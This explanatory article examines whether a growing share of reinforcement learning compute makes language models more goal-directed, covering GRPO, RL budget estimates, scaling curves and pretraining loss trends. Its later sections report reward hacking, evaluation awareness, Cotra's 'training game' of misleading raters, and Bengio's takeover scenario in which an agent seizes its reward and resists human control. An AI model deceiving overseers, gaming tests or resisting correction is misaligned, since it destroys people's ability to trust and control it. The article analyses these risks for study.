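# Does a rising share of reinforcement learning compute make AI models more agentic?

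## Training stages, compute and what "agentic" means

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task repeatedly, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use RL after pretraining, a first stage in which a model learns to predict text. RL began as a small addition to pretraining and has become a large part of some training budgets. Much of the newer RL uses tasks that take many steps, such as repairing software or researching a question on the web. Researchers disagree about how this affects a model's behaviour, including whether more RL makes models more "agentic".

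### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, a model goes through a very large body of text, repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the actual next token more probable. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text that was not in its training data, so lower is better.

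Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled habit of answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

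The difference comes from post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction, but on chosen examples of questions with good answers. A person or another model has to produce those answers beforehand. RL needs only a way to tell better attempts from worse ones, and it also steers the model away from the worse ones.

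### One RL update, step by step

A well-documented method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). "Policy" is the RL term for the model that chooses actions. The company later used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1 and an experimental version, R1-Zero, which went straight from base model to RL. The settings below are for R1-Zero and come from *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025).

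The model receives a question, say in mathematics, and generates 16 separate attempts at it, called rollouts. Chance plays a part in picking each token, so the attempts differ. A program checks each final answer against the known one. To keep the example simple, let a right answer score 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO then compares each score with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

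Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, "std" is the standard deviation of the scores, and $A_i$ is the attempt's "advantage". Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training changes the weights to make the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been about +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, no score differs from the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

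GRPO also limits how much an update can gain by changing the probability of an output, and it penalizes drift away from a reference copy of the model. Changes still accumulate over many updates. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million rollouts in total. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

When an attempt is scored only at the end, GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage, so it does not separate the step that solved the problem from the rest of the attempt. If successful attempts also tend to contain some unrelated habit, training strengthens that habit too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In the paper's setting, one update changes the average level of a trait by the covariance between the trait and the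 factor by which the update multiplies each response's probability.

RL also requires a model that already succeeds sometimes, because it strengthens successes. A model with random weights would almost never produce a correct solution, so developers always start RL on language models from a pretrained model, as Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*.

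### Where the reward comes from

RL from human feedback (RLHF), the method that ChatGPT made famous, bases its scores on preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores the attempts. An episode consists of one prompt and one answer. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, optimisation can exploit its errors. DeepSeek-AI encountered this problem with R1, although another language model, rather than people, made the helpfulness comparisons. The company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's second RL stage, because longer use risked teaching R1 to raise its scores without improving its answers.

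RL with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result, such as a test suite for code or a known answer in mathematics. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the project behind the model that gave the short answer about Bush. Flattery can't raise the score this kind of program gives, but the program can still miss errors. A test suite, for example, catches only the mistakes that its tests cover.

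In RL on long tasks with tools, the model issues a command, reads the output, and issues another, and may continue for hours. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, reproduced Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The median mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes and a single turn, while the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. When the only score comes after 249 turns, it is hard to tell which turns contributed to the result, a problem that *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes as largely unsolved. Finer-grained scoring might help, but the survey warns that it could encourage reward hacking or punish useful exploration.

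These categories overlap. A software task that ends with a test suite is both long and verifiable. When no program can judge the result, developers often use another language model to grade it. "More RL" can therefore mean more training of quite different kinds.

### Counting the compute

The usual measure of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. The largest runs take more than 10^26 of them. The RL compute share is a fraction:

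RL compute share = FLOPs spent on RL ÷ FLOPs spent on all training of the released model

Shen and colleagues use such a fraction in their experiments with small chess-playing language models. They count FLOPs rather than running time, which also depends on how efficiently the hardware handles each stage. The split between stages matters as well as the total. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, has argued that a single sum of FLOPs hides how much capability a small amount of reasoning training can add.

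Published figures often measure something slightly different from RL's share of training compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the RL for R1-Zero at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, measured in GPU hours. As a share of the two stages together, that is 3.6%. The gap is small here but widens quickly as RL compute grows. A developer who uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining has a ratio of 100% and a share of 50%. "Reasoning training" is also an imprecise measure of RL because, as The Decoder noted, it can include supervised fine-tuning as well.

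The share defined above covers the training of one released model, and confusing it with a company-wide figure is a more serious mistake. Lambert's talk also included an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL would take 55% of the combined compute of Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2026. That estimate describes how the two companies use their machines and doesn't give the RL share of any particular model.

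### What "agentic" covers

The word "agentic" is less clearly defined than "compute". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) criticizes how loosely the related word "agent" is used. An earlier paper, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), associates agency with four characteristics: how little instruction a system needs about its methods, how directly it affects the world, how far it acts as if it had an objective, and how far ahead it plans. A system can increase in one of these without increasing in another, so the claim that RL makes models more agentic can be tested only after someone specifies which property should increase. Three candidates are well suited to measurement.

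*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". In its experiments, most models could estimate the height of a block reasonably well from repeated noisy measurements when that was the whole task. When the same estimate was one step in building a tower, they often took too few measurements, and so did not make full use of an ability they had.

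Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs instead of computing them would pass its tests but be useless on other inputs.

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its use of that knowledge. Evaluation awareness, the part that has caused the most trouble so far, is a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to OpenAI, it has already influenced the results of evaluations that judge a model's alignment by its behaviour. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would appear better aligned than it is.

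None of these is the same as skill at long tasks, which developers are trying to improve with RL on those tasks. If a job has 100 steps and one error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such jobs. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%. The second model looks far more persistent, but it may just make fewer errors. Low skill can also be mistaken for a lack of goal pursuit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability and be little evidence of whether the agent was pursuing the goal.

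This rests on the distinction between capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with the job of assigning staff to tasks. A system may be able to find the most productive arrangement and still produce poor ones because it favours or disfavours people of a certain age or gender. More skill at scheduling would not fix that. More capability generally helps, while either too much or too little of a propensity such as caution can do harm.

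Skill at long tasks is a capability. Under Everitt and colleagues' definition, goal-directedness is a propensity that one can judge only against a known level of capability. Reward hacking requires both, since a model must be able to find a flaw in a test and be inclined to exploit it. Situational awareness also combines the ability to recognize a test with a propensity to act differently because of it. RL raises capability, so if hacking increases after more RL, the model may have become more inclined to cheat, or it may only have become better at spotting opportunities.

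### Four answers

Four answers to the question are on offer, and they can be true in part and in combination.

- **RL builds goal pursuit.** Rewarding a model for results over millions of attempts gives it a general tendency to push towards goals, and more RL gives it more of that tendency.
- **RL brings out what was there.** Pretraining on human text supplies the abilities and patterns of behaviour, and RL makes some of them more frequent, a position that Lambert calls the elicitation interpretation.
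- **The content of the reward decides.** A model picks up whatever its training environments pay for, along with whatever happens to accompany success in them, so the same amount of RL can produce very different behaviour.
- **General capability drives everything.** More capable models are more goal-directed, better at hacking and more aware of their situation however they became capable, and RL compute share adds nothing once capability is known.

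## How much training compute now goes to reinforcement learning

As of early December 2026, no leading US laboratory publishes the RL compute share of a current model. The available figures are a few outside estimates and numbers that companies released for other purposes, such as in a launch presentation or a cost table in a scientific paper. The units vary, and some figures cover all post-training rather than RL alone. Even so, RL compute has clearly grown relative to pretraining. In the first months of 2025, the RL budgets that outsiders could quantify ranged from under 0.01% to about 20% of pretraining compute. By February 2026, one company had reported RL compute on the scale of its pretraining compute, and another had reported using more compute for post-training than for pretraining.

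### The published budgets

When OpenAI launched its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it presented a chart of scores on the AIME mathematics competition against training compute. The chart put the final o3 at ten times the compute of o1, released four months earlier, but OpenAI didn't explain what the compute axis counted and gave no absolute figure for either model. In May 2025 Epoch AI concluded that the axis almost certainly showed RL compute, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if the axis covered all training. Later data support that reading, because they suggest the tenfold increase hardly changed the base model. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives almost the same pretraining loss for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, 0.904, and a barely lower one for o3, 0.902.

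DeepSeek has been more open, though its figures came late. Early in 2025 Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that the RL for R1 took about 6×10^23 FLOPs, generated some 2 trillion tokens and cost about $1 million. That would be about 20% of the pretraining cost of R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek published its own figures in September 2025 with the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1*. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, R1 took 41,000, and making fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total cost was $294,000, at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 2.66 million GPU-hours on the same type of chip.

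Nvidia reported using 140,000 H100 chip-hours for the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a reasoning model derived from Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI converts this to about 10^23 FLOPs, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain the original Llama. The RL stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less, running for 90 steps with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts per problem. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, which is Epoch AI's guess from a graph, the stage generated about 460 million tokens and used under 10^20 FLOPs. The Chinese company MiniMax reported in June 2025 that RL for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800 chips and cost $534,700.

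The large figures begin in July 2025, when xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with RL at pretraining scale, using ten times the RL compute of Grok 3's reasoning version. Its chart showed the two stages using about equal compute, but xAI gave no FLOP count. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that the post-training budget of DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost. In February 2026, Cursor said that post-training its coding model Composer 1.5 had used more compute than pretraining the base model.

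| Date | Model | Figure | Compared with pretraining | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | About 6×10^23 FLOPs; $1 million | About 20% | Epoch AI, estimate |
| Spring 2025 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | 140,000 H100-hours | Under 1% | Nvidia; comparison by Epoch AI |
| Spring 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning | Under 10^20 FLOPs | Under 0.01% | Epoch AI, from Microsoft's report |
| April 2025 | o3 | 10 times o1 | Not given | OpenAI; Epoch AI reads it as RL |
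| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | $534,700 | Not given | MiniMax |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 10 times Grok 3's reasoning version | About equal | xAI |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero | 147,000 H800-hours; $294,000 | 5.5% of GPU-hours | DeepSeek |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training | Above 10% of cost | DeepSeek |
| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | All post-training | Above 100% | Cursor |

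Cursor specialises in programming and has a strong incentive to spend money on RL for programming tasks, so its ratio in the table is a poor guide to the ratio for a general-purpose model from OpenAI or Google. The most recent general-purpose model in the table is DeepSeek-V3.2, and its figure is only a lower bound.

### From tokens to FLOPs

One can estimate the share directly from the number of tokens a developer trained on and N, the number of active parameters, meaning the weights used to process any one token. Many large models use only a minority of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

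To process one token, a model with N active parameters performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 2N FLOPs. Calculating how each weight should change takes about another 4N, so pretraining uses about 6N FLOPs per token. In RL, the model must first generate the token, which takes 2N, and then train on it, which takes 6N. The total is about 8N per token if the model trains on each token once.

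DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOPs}$$

RL worth 10% of that would be 3.3×10^23 FLOPs. At 8N per token, this pays for about 1.1 trillion generated tokens.

Because N appears in both stages, it cancels out of the share. With $T_{RL}$ for the tokens generated in RL and $T_{pre}$ for the pretraining tokens,

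$$\text{RL compute share} = \frac{8\,T_{RL}}{6\,T_{pre} + 8\,T_{RL}}$$

With the 1.1 trillion tokens in the example, RL accounts for 9% of training compute. To match the compute used for pretraining, DeepSeek would have had to generate about 11 trillion tokens during RL, three-quarters as many as it pretrained on.

The factor of 8 is a rule of thumb. Comparing every token with a reference copy of the model, as GRPO does, adds 2N. Training on the same attempt twice adds 6N. A developer may also discard groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, because they provide no training signal, and those tokens use only the 2N needed to generate them. The rule underestimates compute for very long attempts because it leaves out the work of relating each new token to all the earlier ones. Epoch AI used 6N for Phi-4-reasoning, while its numbers for R1 fit 8N.

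The rule can also be used to check the early estimate for R1. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million rollouts. If they averaged 10,000 tokens each, the total was 53 billion tokens and about 1.6×10^22 FLOPs, or 0.5% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. Erdil's estimate of 2 trillion tokens was nearly forty times higher, though in dollars it was only three or four times too high.

### Why GPU-hours give a larger share

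On the same assumption about length, R1-Zero's RL used about 0.5% as many FLOPs as pretraining, but 3.8% as many GPU-hours. The percentages differ because RL used a smaller share of the chips' capacity. An H800 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, so DeepSeek's 101,000 GPU-hours could have delivered about 3.6×10^23 FLOPs. The RL run used only around 4% of that capacity. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used about 35% of the capacity available to it.

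RL uses chips inefficiently mainly because the model has to generate text. In pretraining the text already exists, so the hardware can process thousands of tokens at once. When a model writes, each token depends on the one before it, and the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Some chips may also sit idle, at the same hourly cost as busy ones, while the slowest attempts in a batch finish or a test suite runs.

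To convert FLOPs into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026) had to assume a utilisation rate for each training stage in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They assumed 15–35% for pretraining. For RL, the main text gives 5–20% and the appendix 1–10%, a discrepancy that shows how imprecisely people outside the laboratories know this number. If utilisation is 25% for pretraining and 5% for RL, then RL that uses 10% as many FLOPs as pretraining takes half as many GPU-hours. RL's share of the combined compute is then 9% measured in FLOPs and 33% measured in GPU-hours.

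This affects how to read the DeepSeek-V3.2 figure. DeepSeek gave the budget relative to the pretraining "cost", which it usually reports in GPU-hours and dollars. If the post-training was mostly RL and ran as inefficiently as R1-Zero's, 10% of the cost would be little more than 1% of the FLOPs, and the example's figure of 1.1 trillion tokens would be far too high. It is also unclear whether xAI's chart for Grok 4 measures GPU time or FLOPs. If RL and pretraining used equal GPU time, RL would account for well under half of the FLOPs.

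### Distilled data and discarded experiments

A model can also benefit from RL performed on another model. Before its own RL, Llama-Nemotron Ultra learned to imitate worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4-reasoning did the same with solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. This process, called distillation, counts as supervised fine-tuning. The two models' training compute doesn't include the RL that taught DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini to reason. Epoch AI therefore doubted that the two models' tiny RL shares were a good guide to the shares for models like o1 and o3, which had no stronger reasoning model to copy.

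The problem arises within a single company too. To make DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models with RL, in fields such as mathematics and programming, and then trained the final model on their outputs. The specialists' RL can be counted as part of V3.2's training or separately, depending on the accounting convention. The same question arises on a smaller scale with R1, because DeepSeek used R1-Zero to help make R1's first training examples. R1's own RL stages took at most 41,000 GPU-hours, about 1.5% of pretraining. Adding R1-Zero's hours raises the figure to 5.3%.

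AI companies also use compute for runs that never become a product. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of it went to the final training of released models. Using the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies, they also estimate that final runs took 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai in roughly the year to mid-2025, and 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax in roughly the year to September 2025. Without one video generator, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%. These are all shares of spending, and experiments may account for a smaller share of the actual computation because they tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

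RL may need more of this preliminary work than pretraining does, because developers have to find out which problems and reward models are worth using. Epoch AI warned that the many parallel experiments could use far more compute than the main run. It still makes sense to leave them out when asking how RL changes a model, because a discarded run does not change the released weights, although developers may use its results to choose the final model's training tasks.

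### A forecast of parity

Based on the step from o1 to o3, Epoch AI forecast in May 2025 that RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months. Its growth would then have to slow to that of training compute as a whole, which was about fourfold a year. A developer can quickly move chips from pretraining to RL while RL is small, but once RL takes up a large part of the budget, further growth requires more chips.

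The forecast depended on how much compute RL already used, which nobody outside the laboratories knew. Epoch AI used R1 as a rough stand-in for o1 because the two had similar scores. It also cited a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that every company was still spending little on RL and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Amodei added that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Epoch AI estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10^26 FLOPs, about the size of the largest training runs at the time.

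RL compute that starts at 6×10^23 FLOPs and grows tenfold every three to five months reaches 10^26 FLOPs in 7 to 11 months. If it starts at the R1-Zero recount of 1.6×10^22 FLOPs, it takes 11 to 19 months. Neither calculation is reliable for OpenAI, because o1 was probably a larger model than R1 and could have used a vastly different amount of RL compute.

xAI announced Grok 4 two months after the forecast. If its chart is a fair picture, one company had reached parity well within the year that Epoch AI allowed. Cursor's statement came nine months after the forecast and is weaker evidence for it, because the forecast concerned the largest training runs in the world and Cursor compared Composer 1.5 only with its own base model. DeepSeek points the other way. Seven months on, with every incentive to advertise a large RL effort, it claimed a little over a tenth. The forecast therefore looks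 right about the direction and roughly right about the speed at the fastest-moving company, with no public data to test it at OpenAI or Google.

### What more RL buys

Epoch AI knew of no rigorous work on how performance grows with RL compute when it made its forecast. That changed in October 2025 with *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question. They found that a model's pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

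$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the RL compute, $R_0$ is the pass rate before RL, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

For example, a model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% and $B = 1$ passes 40% of problems at $C_{mid}$. Ten times as much compute adds about 16 points, bringing it to about 56%, and another tenfold increase adds about 3, bringing it to just under 60%. The middle of such a curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic compute axis, so early results from an RL run can easily look like a steady gain for every tenfold increase in compute.

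Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. They also found that some training choices raise the ceiling, while others mainly change how fast a model approaches it. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, for example, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Each curve describes a single recipe applied to a particular base model and set of problems, so the result doesn't put a limit on RL in general. A developer who reaches the flat part of one curve can change the recipe or add new tasks and start on another.

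Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published a more pessimistic estimate the same month in *How Well Does RL Scale?*. Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, one showing AIME scores against training compute and the other showing them against the compute the model uses while answering. Increasing RL compute tenfold improved scores about as much as letting the model think three times as long, and increasing it ten-thousandfold matched a hundredfold increase in thinking. Ord then used earlier estimates of how much pretraining extra thinking time can replace, and estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to produce the gain that a hundredfold increase in pretraining used to bring. Pretraining compute grew roughly a hundredfold from one numbered GPT model to the next.

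Ord thinks part of the explanation is that RL extracts very little information from its compute. Pretraining gets a correction at every token, whereas RL may get a single score for an attempt thousands of tokens long. That can't fully explain the shallower slope, because if RL were always ten thousand times less informative per FLOP, its curve would shift to the right but be just as steep. RL must also become less efficient as training goes on, which would happen if attempts got longer. If attempts grow in proportion to the number of training steps, a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. Developers can limit the length of attempts, so they may be able to avoid some of this loss of efficiency.

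Ord's numbers also come from one model family and one mathematics competition, and developers don't choose between the stages on compute efficiency alone. Pretraining text contains few records of someone working through a 200-step software repair, with every command and error message included. If RL is the only practical way to teach such work, a company may use a great deal of it even if it improves the model less per unit of compute than pretraining does. In any case, the first few tenfold increases in RL added little to total training compute only because RL started from almost nothing. Once a company uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL would multiply its total training compute by more than five.

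### Pretraining speeds up again

The share also depends on pretraining, which changed little at OpenAI for some time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed, held-out set of code from its own codebase. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt this measure for shared safety standards.

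*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens. o1's loss of 0.904 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to about 47%.

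METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that pretraining loss has begun to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for this speedup as about 4 to 10 times.

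Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's base models barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except for the larger GPT-4.5. Progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the recent rapid improvement reflects catching up and may not last.

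Ord has suggested that the bend may be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the set of held-out code is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Anthropic's data offer a partial check. Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In the values that 机器之心 reproduces, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. That is about 0.018 a year in the first period and 0.031 in the second. Only the change of pace, not the loss itself, can be compared with OpenAI's, and it is less than twofold. Pretraining progress has sped up at both companies, but only OpenAI's data show a sevenfold increase.

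General capability has not accelerated to match. METR compared OpenAI's losses with two capability indices, ECI and MCI, and neither index shows the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's hypothesis that the mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This would fit R1-Zero, whose attempts grew longer as RL improved its scores, since a base model's loss can't reflect skills the model learns later.

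A falling loss doesn't show how much compute went into pretraining either. Raschka wished for the same plot with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI has not supplied one. Anthropic has released only one bound. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, stated that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, some far less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Laboratories usually keep such numbers secret, and McCandlish accepted that disclosure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage.

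Whether the bound covers RL is less well documented than the bound itself. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that McCandlish clarified on X that the bound includes post-training and RL. 机器之心, summarising Kaplan, lists RL beside experiments and synthetic data as still needing enormous amounts of compute, which could suggest that RL is counted separately. McCandlish's clarification is better evidence because it is direct, though it is reported second-hand. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the bound, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too.

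If the bound includes RL, then RL for most of the 2026 Claude models used less compute than the largest complete training runs of early 2025, and it never reached the absolute level that Epoch AI had in mind. RL could still have been a large share of the total. A model trained with 8×10^25 FLOPs would be under the bound whether Anthropic used a tenth of that compute for RL or two-thirds.

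## The case that more reinforcement learning makes models more goal-directed

Shifting compute from pretraining to RL changes what training rewards. Some researchers argue that it also makes the finished model pursue its goals more strongly, whatever those goals are. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a version of this argument in 2022, before RL budgets grew large. At the time, RL on language models mostly meant training them to please human raters. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, and a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published their versions in 2025, when reasoning models were already on sale.

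### The argument in five steps

1. Pretraining rewards a model for matching text, most of which people wrote. The model gains nothing by steering events.
2. RL on long tasks rewards a result. Training strengthens whatever the model did in the attempts that reached it, whether or not a person would have done the same.
3. Some habits help with a great many tasks. They include planning ahead, carrying on after a setback, and gathering resources such as information, access or computing time.
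4. Successful attempts therefore contain these habits more often than failed ones do, so more outcome-based training makes the habits stronger.
5. Because the habits helped on so many different tasks in training, the model also brings them to tasks it has never seen.

The conclusion is about a general tendency to pursue goals, whatever they are. A model with this tendency might work persistently on a harmless request or on something nobody asked for.

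### Where Cotra, Byrnes and Bengio differ

Cotra's essay, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes a hypothetical company that trains one very capable model on human feedback across a wide range of computer tasks. The raters reward results that look good to them, so the model can score highest by working out what they will approve of, which sometimes means misleading them. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". A model that stayed honest even when honesty slightly lowered its score would get less reinforcement. Cotra's conclusion assumes that companies race to build more powerful AI, that this method scales to very powerful systems, and that developers take only the obvious precautions.

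In *Foom & Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard*, Byrnes sharply distinguishes pretraining from RL. A model that learns during pretraining to expect a certain word from a person also learns to output that word, so it picks up human conduct, including restraint, whether or not restraint is useful to it. RL does not pass on human conduct in this way. Byrnes expects an agent that chooses actions purely for their results to be ruthless unless its reward function gives it a reason not to be, and considers designing such a function an unsolved problem. The argument is mainly about a future kind of AI that would learn more like a brain. Byrnes is less worried about today's language models because imitation supplies most of their abilities, which implies that they become more worrying as RL supplies more.

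*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Bengio and colleagues, argues that a model trained to imitate people can pick up their self-preservation and deceit, and that RL adds the pursuit of reward. In the extreme case, an agent takes control of the mechanism that rewards it and then has a reason to stop people from regaining control. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

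These differences affect what measurements should show. If Byrnes is right, a language model with very little RL should show little goal pursuit of its own, but if Bengio and colleagues are right, it may already show a good deal, which RL increases. Cotra's argument depends heavily on scoring errors, so the quality of the raters matters as well as the amount of training.

### How well the steps hold

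**Prediction rewards matching people.** This is largely true of the training objective. The text already exists when the model predicts it, so a prediction can't change what comes next, and training never favours an output for its consequences. But the text is full of people pursuing goals. To predict the next move in a chess game or the next email in a fraud, a model has to represent what somebody is trying to achieve. A base model can therefore play a determined character or an idle one, depending on the text. Distillation also complicates the claim, because it can pass on habits that another model learned through RL.

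**Outcome reward favours whatever reaches the outcome.** This is true by definition when the score depends only on the result, but it applies only to strategies the model tries. In R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, a strategy the model would attempt once in a million would have appeared about five times, while one it would attempt once in a trillion would almost certainly never have appeared, however well it might have scored. Penalties for drifting from a reference copy of the model narrow the search further.

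Within those limits, outcome reward supports the argument because it is biased towards persistence. Suppose a model can't complete a task the way its designers intended. An attempt that stops and reports the problem scores zero, like any other failure, while one that finds a way around the obstacle scores one. Unless the designers also reward the model for stopping or asking a question, all the training signal from that task favours carrying on.

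**Planning, persistence and gathering resources help with almost any task.** Planning and persistence plainly help with a software repair that takes hundreds of turns. The benefit of gathering resources is harder to assess. In a typical programming environment the model can read more files or run more tests, but it can't acquire money, machines or influence, so training has little chance to reward acquiring them. The older theoretical support is also indirect. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alex Turner and colleagues, proved that in certain simplified environments, keeping many options open is best for most possible goals. The theorem describes agents that choose perfectly, which no trained language model does.

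**More training selects for the habits.** A small calculation shows how this could happen. Let a fraction $p$ of attempts show some habit, such as going back to check an earlier step. Let $a$ be the success rate with the habit and $b$ the success rate without it. The fraction of *successful* attempts that show the habit is

$$p' = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose 10% of attempts show the habit, and it doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%. Then 18% of the successful attempts show it. If each round of training made the model behave like its successful attempts, and the two success rates stayed the same, the habit would appear in 31% of attempts after two rounds, 78% after five and 99% after ten. Real updates are much smaller, but they also make the habit more common.

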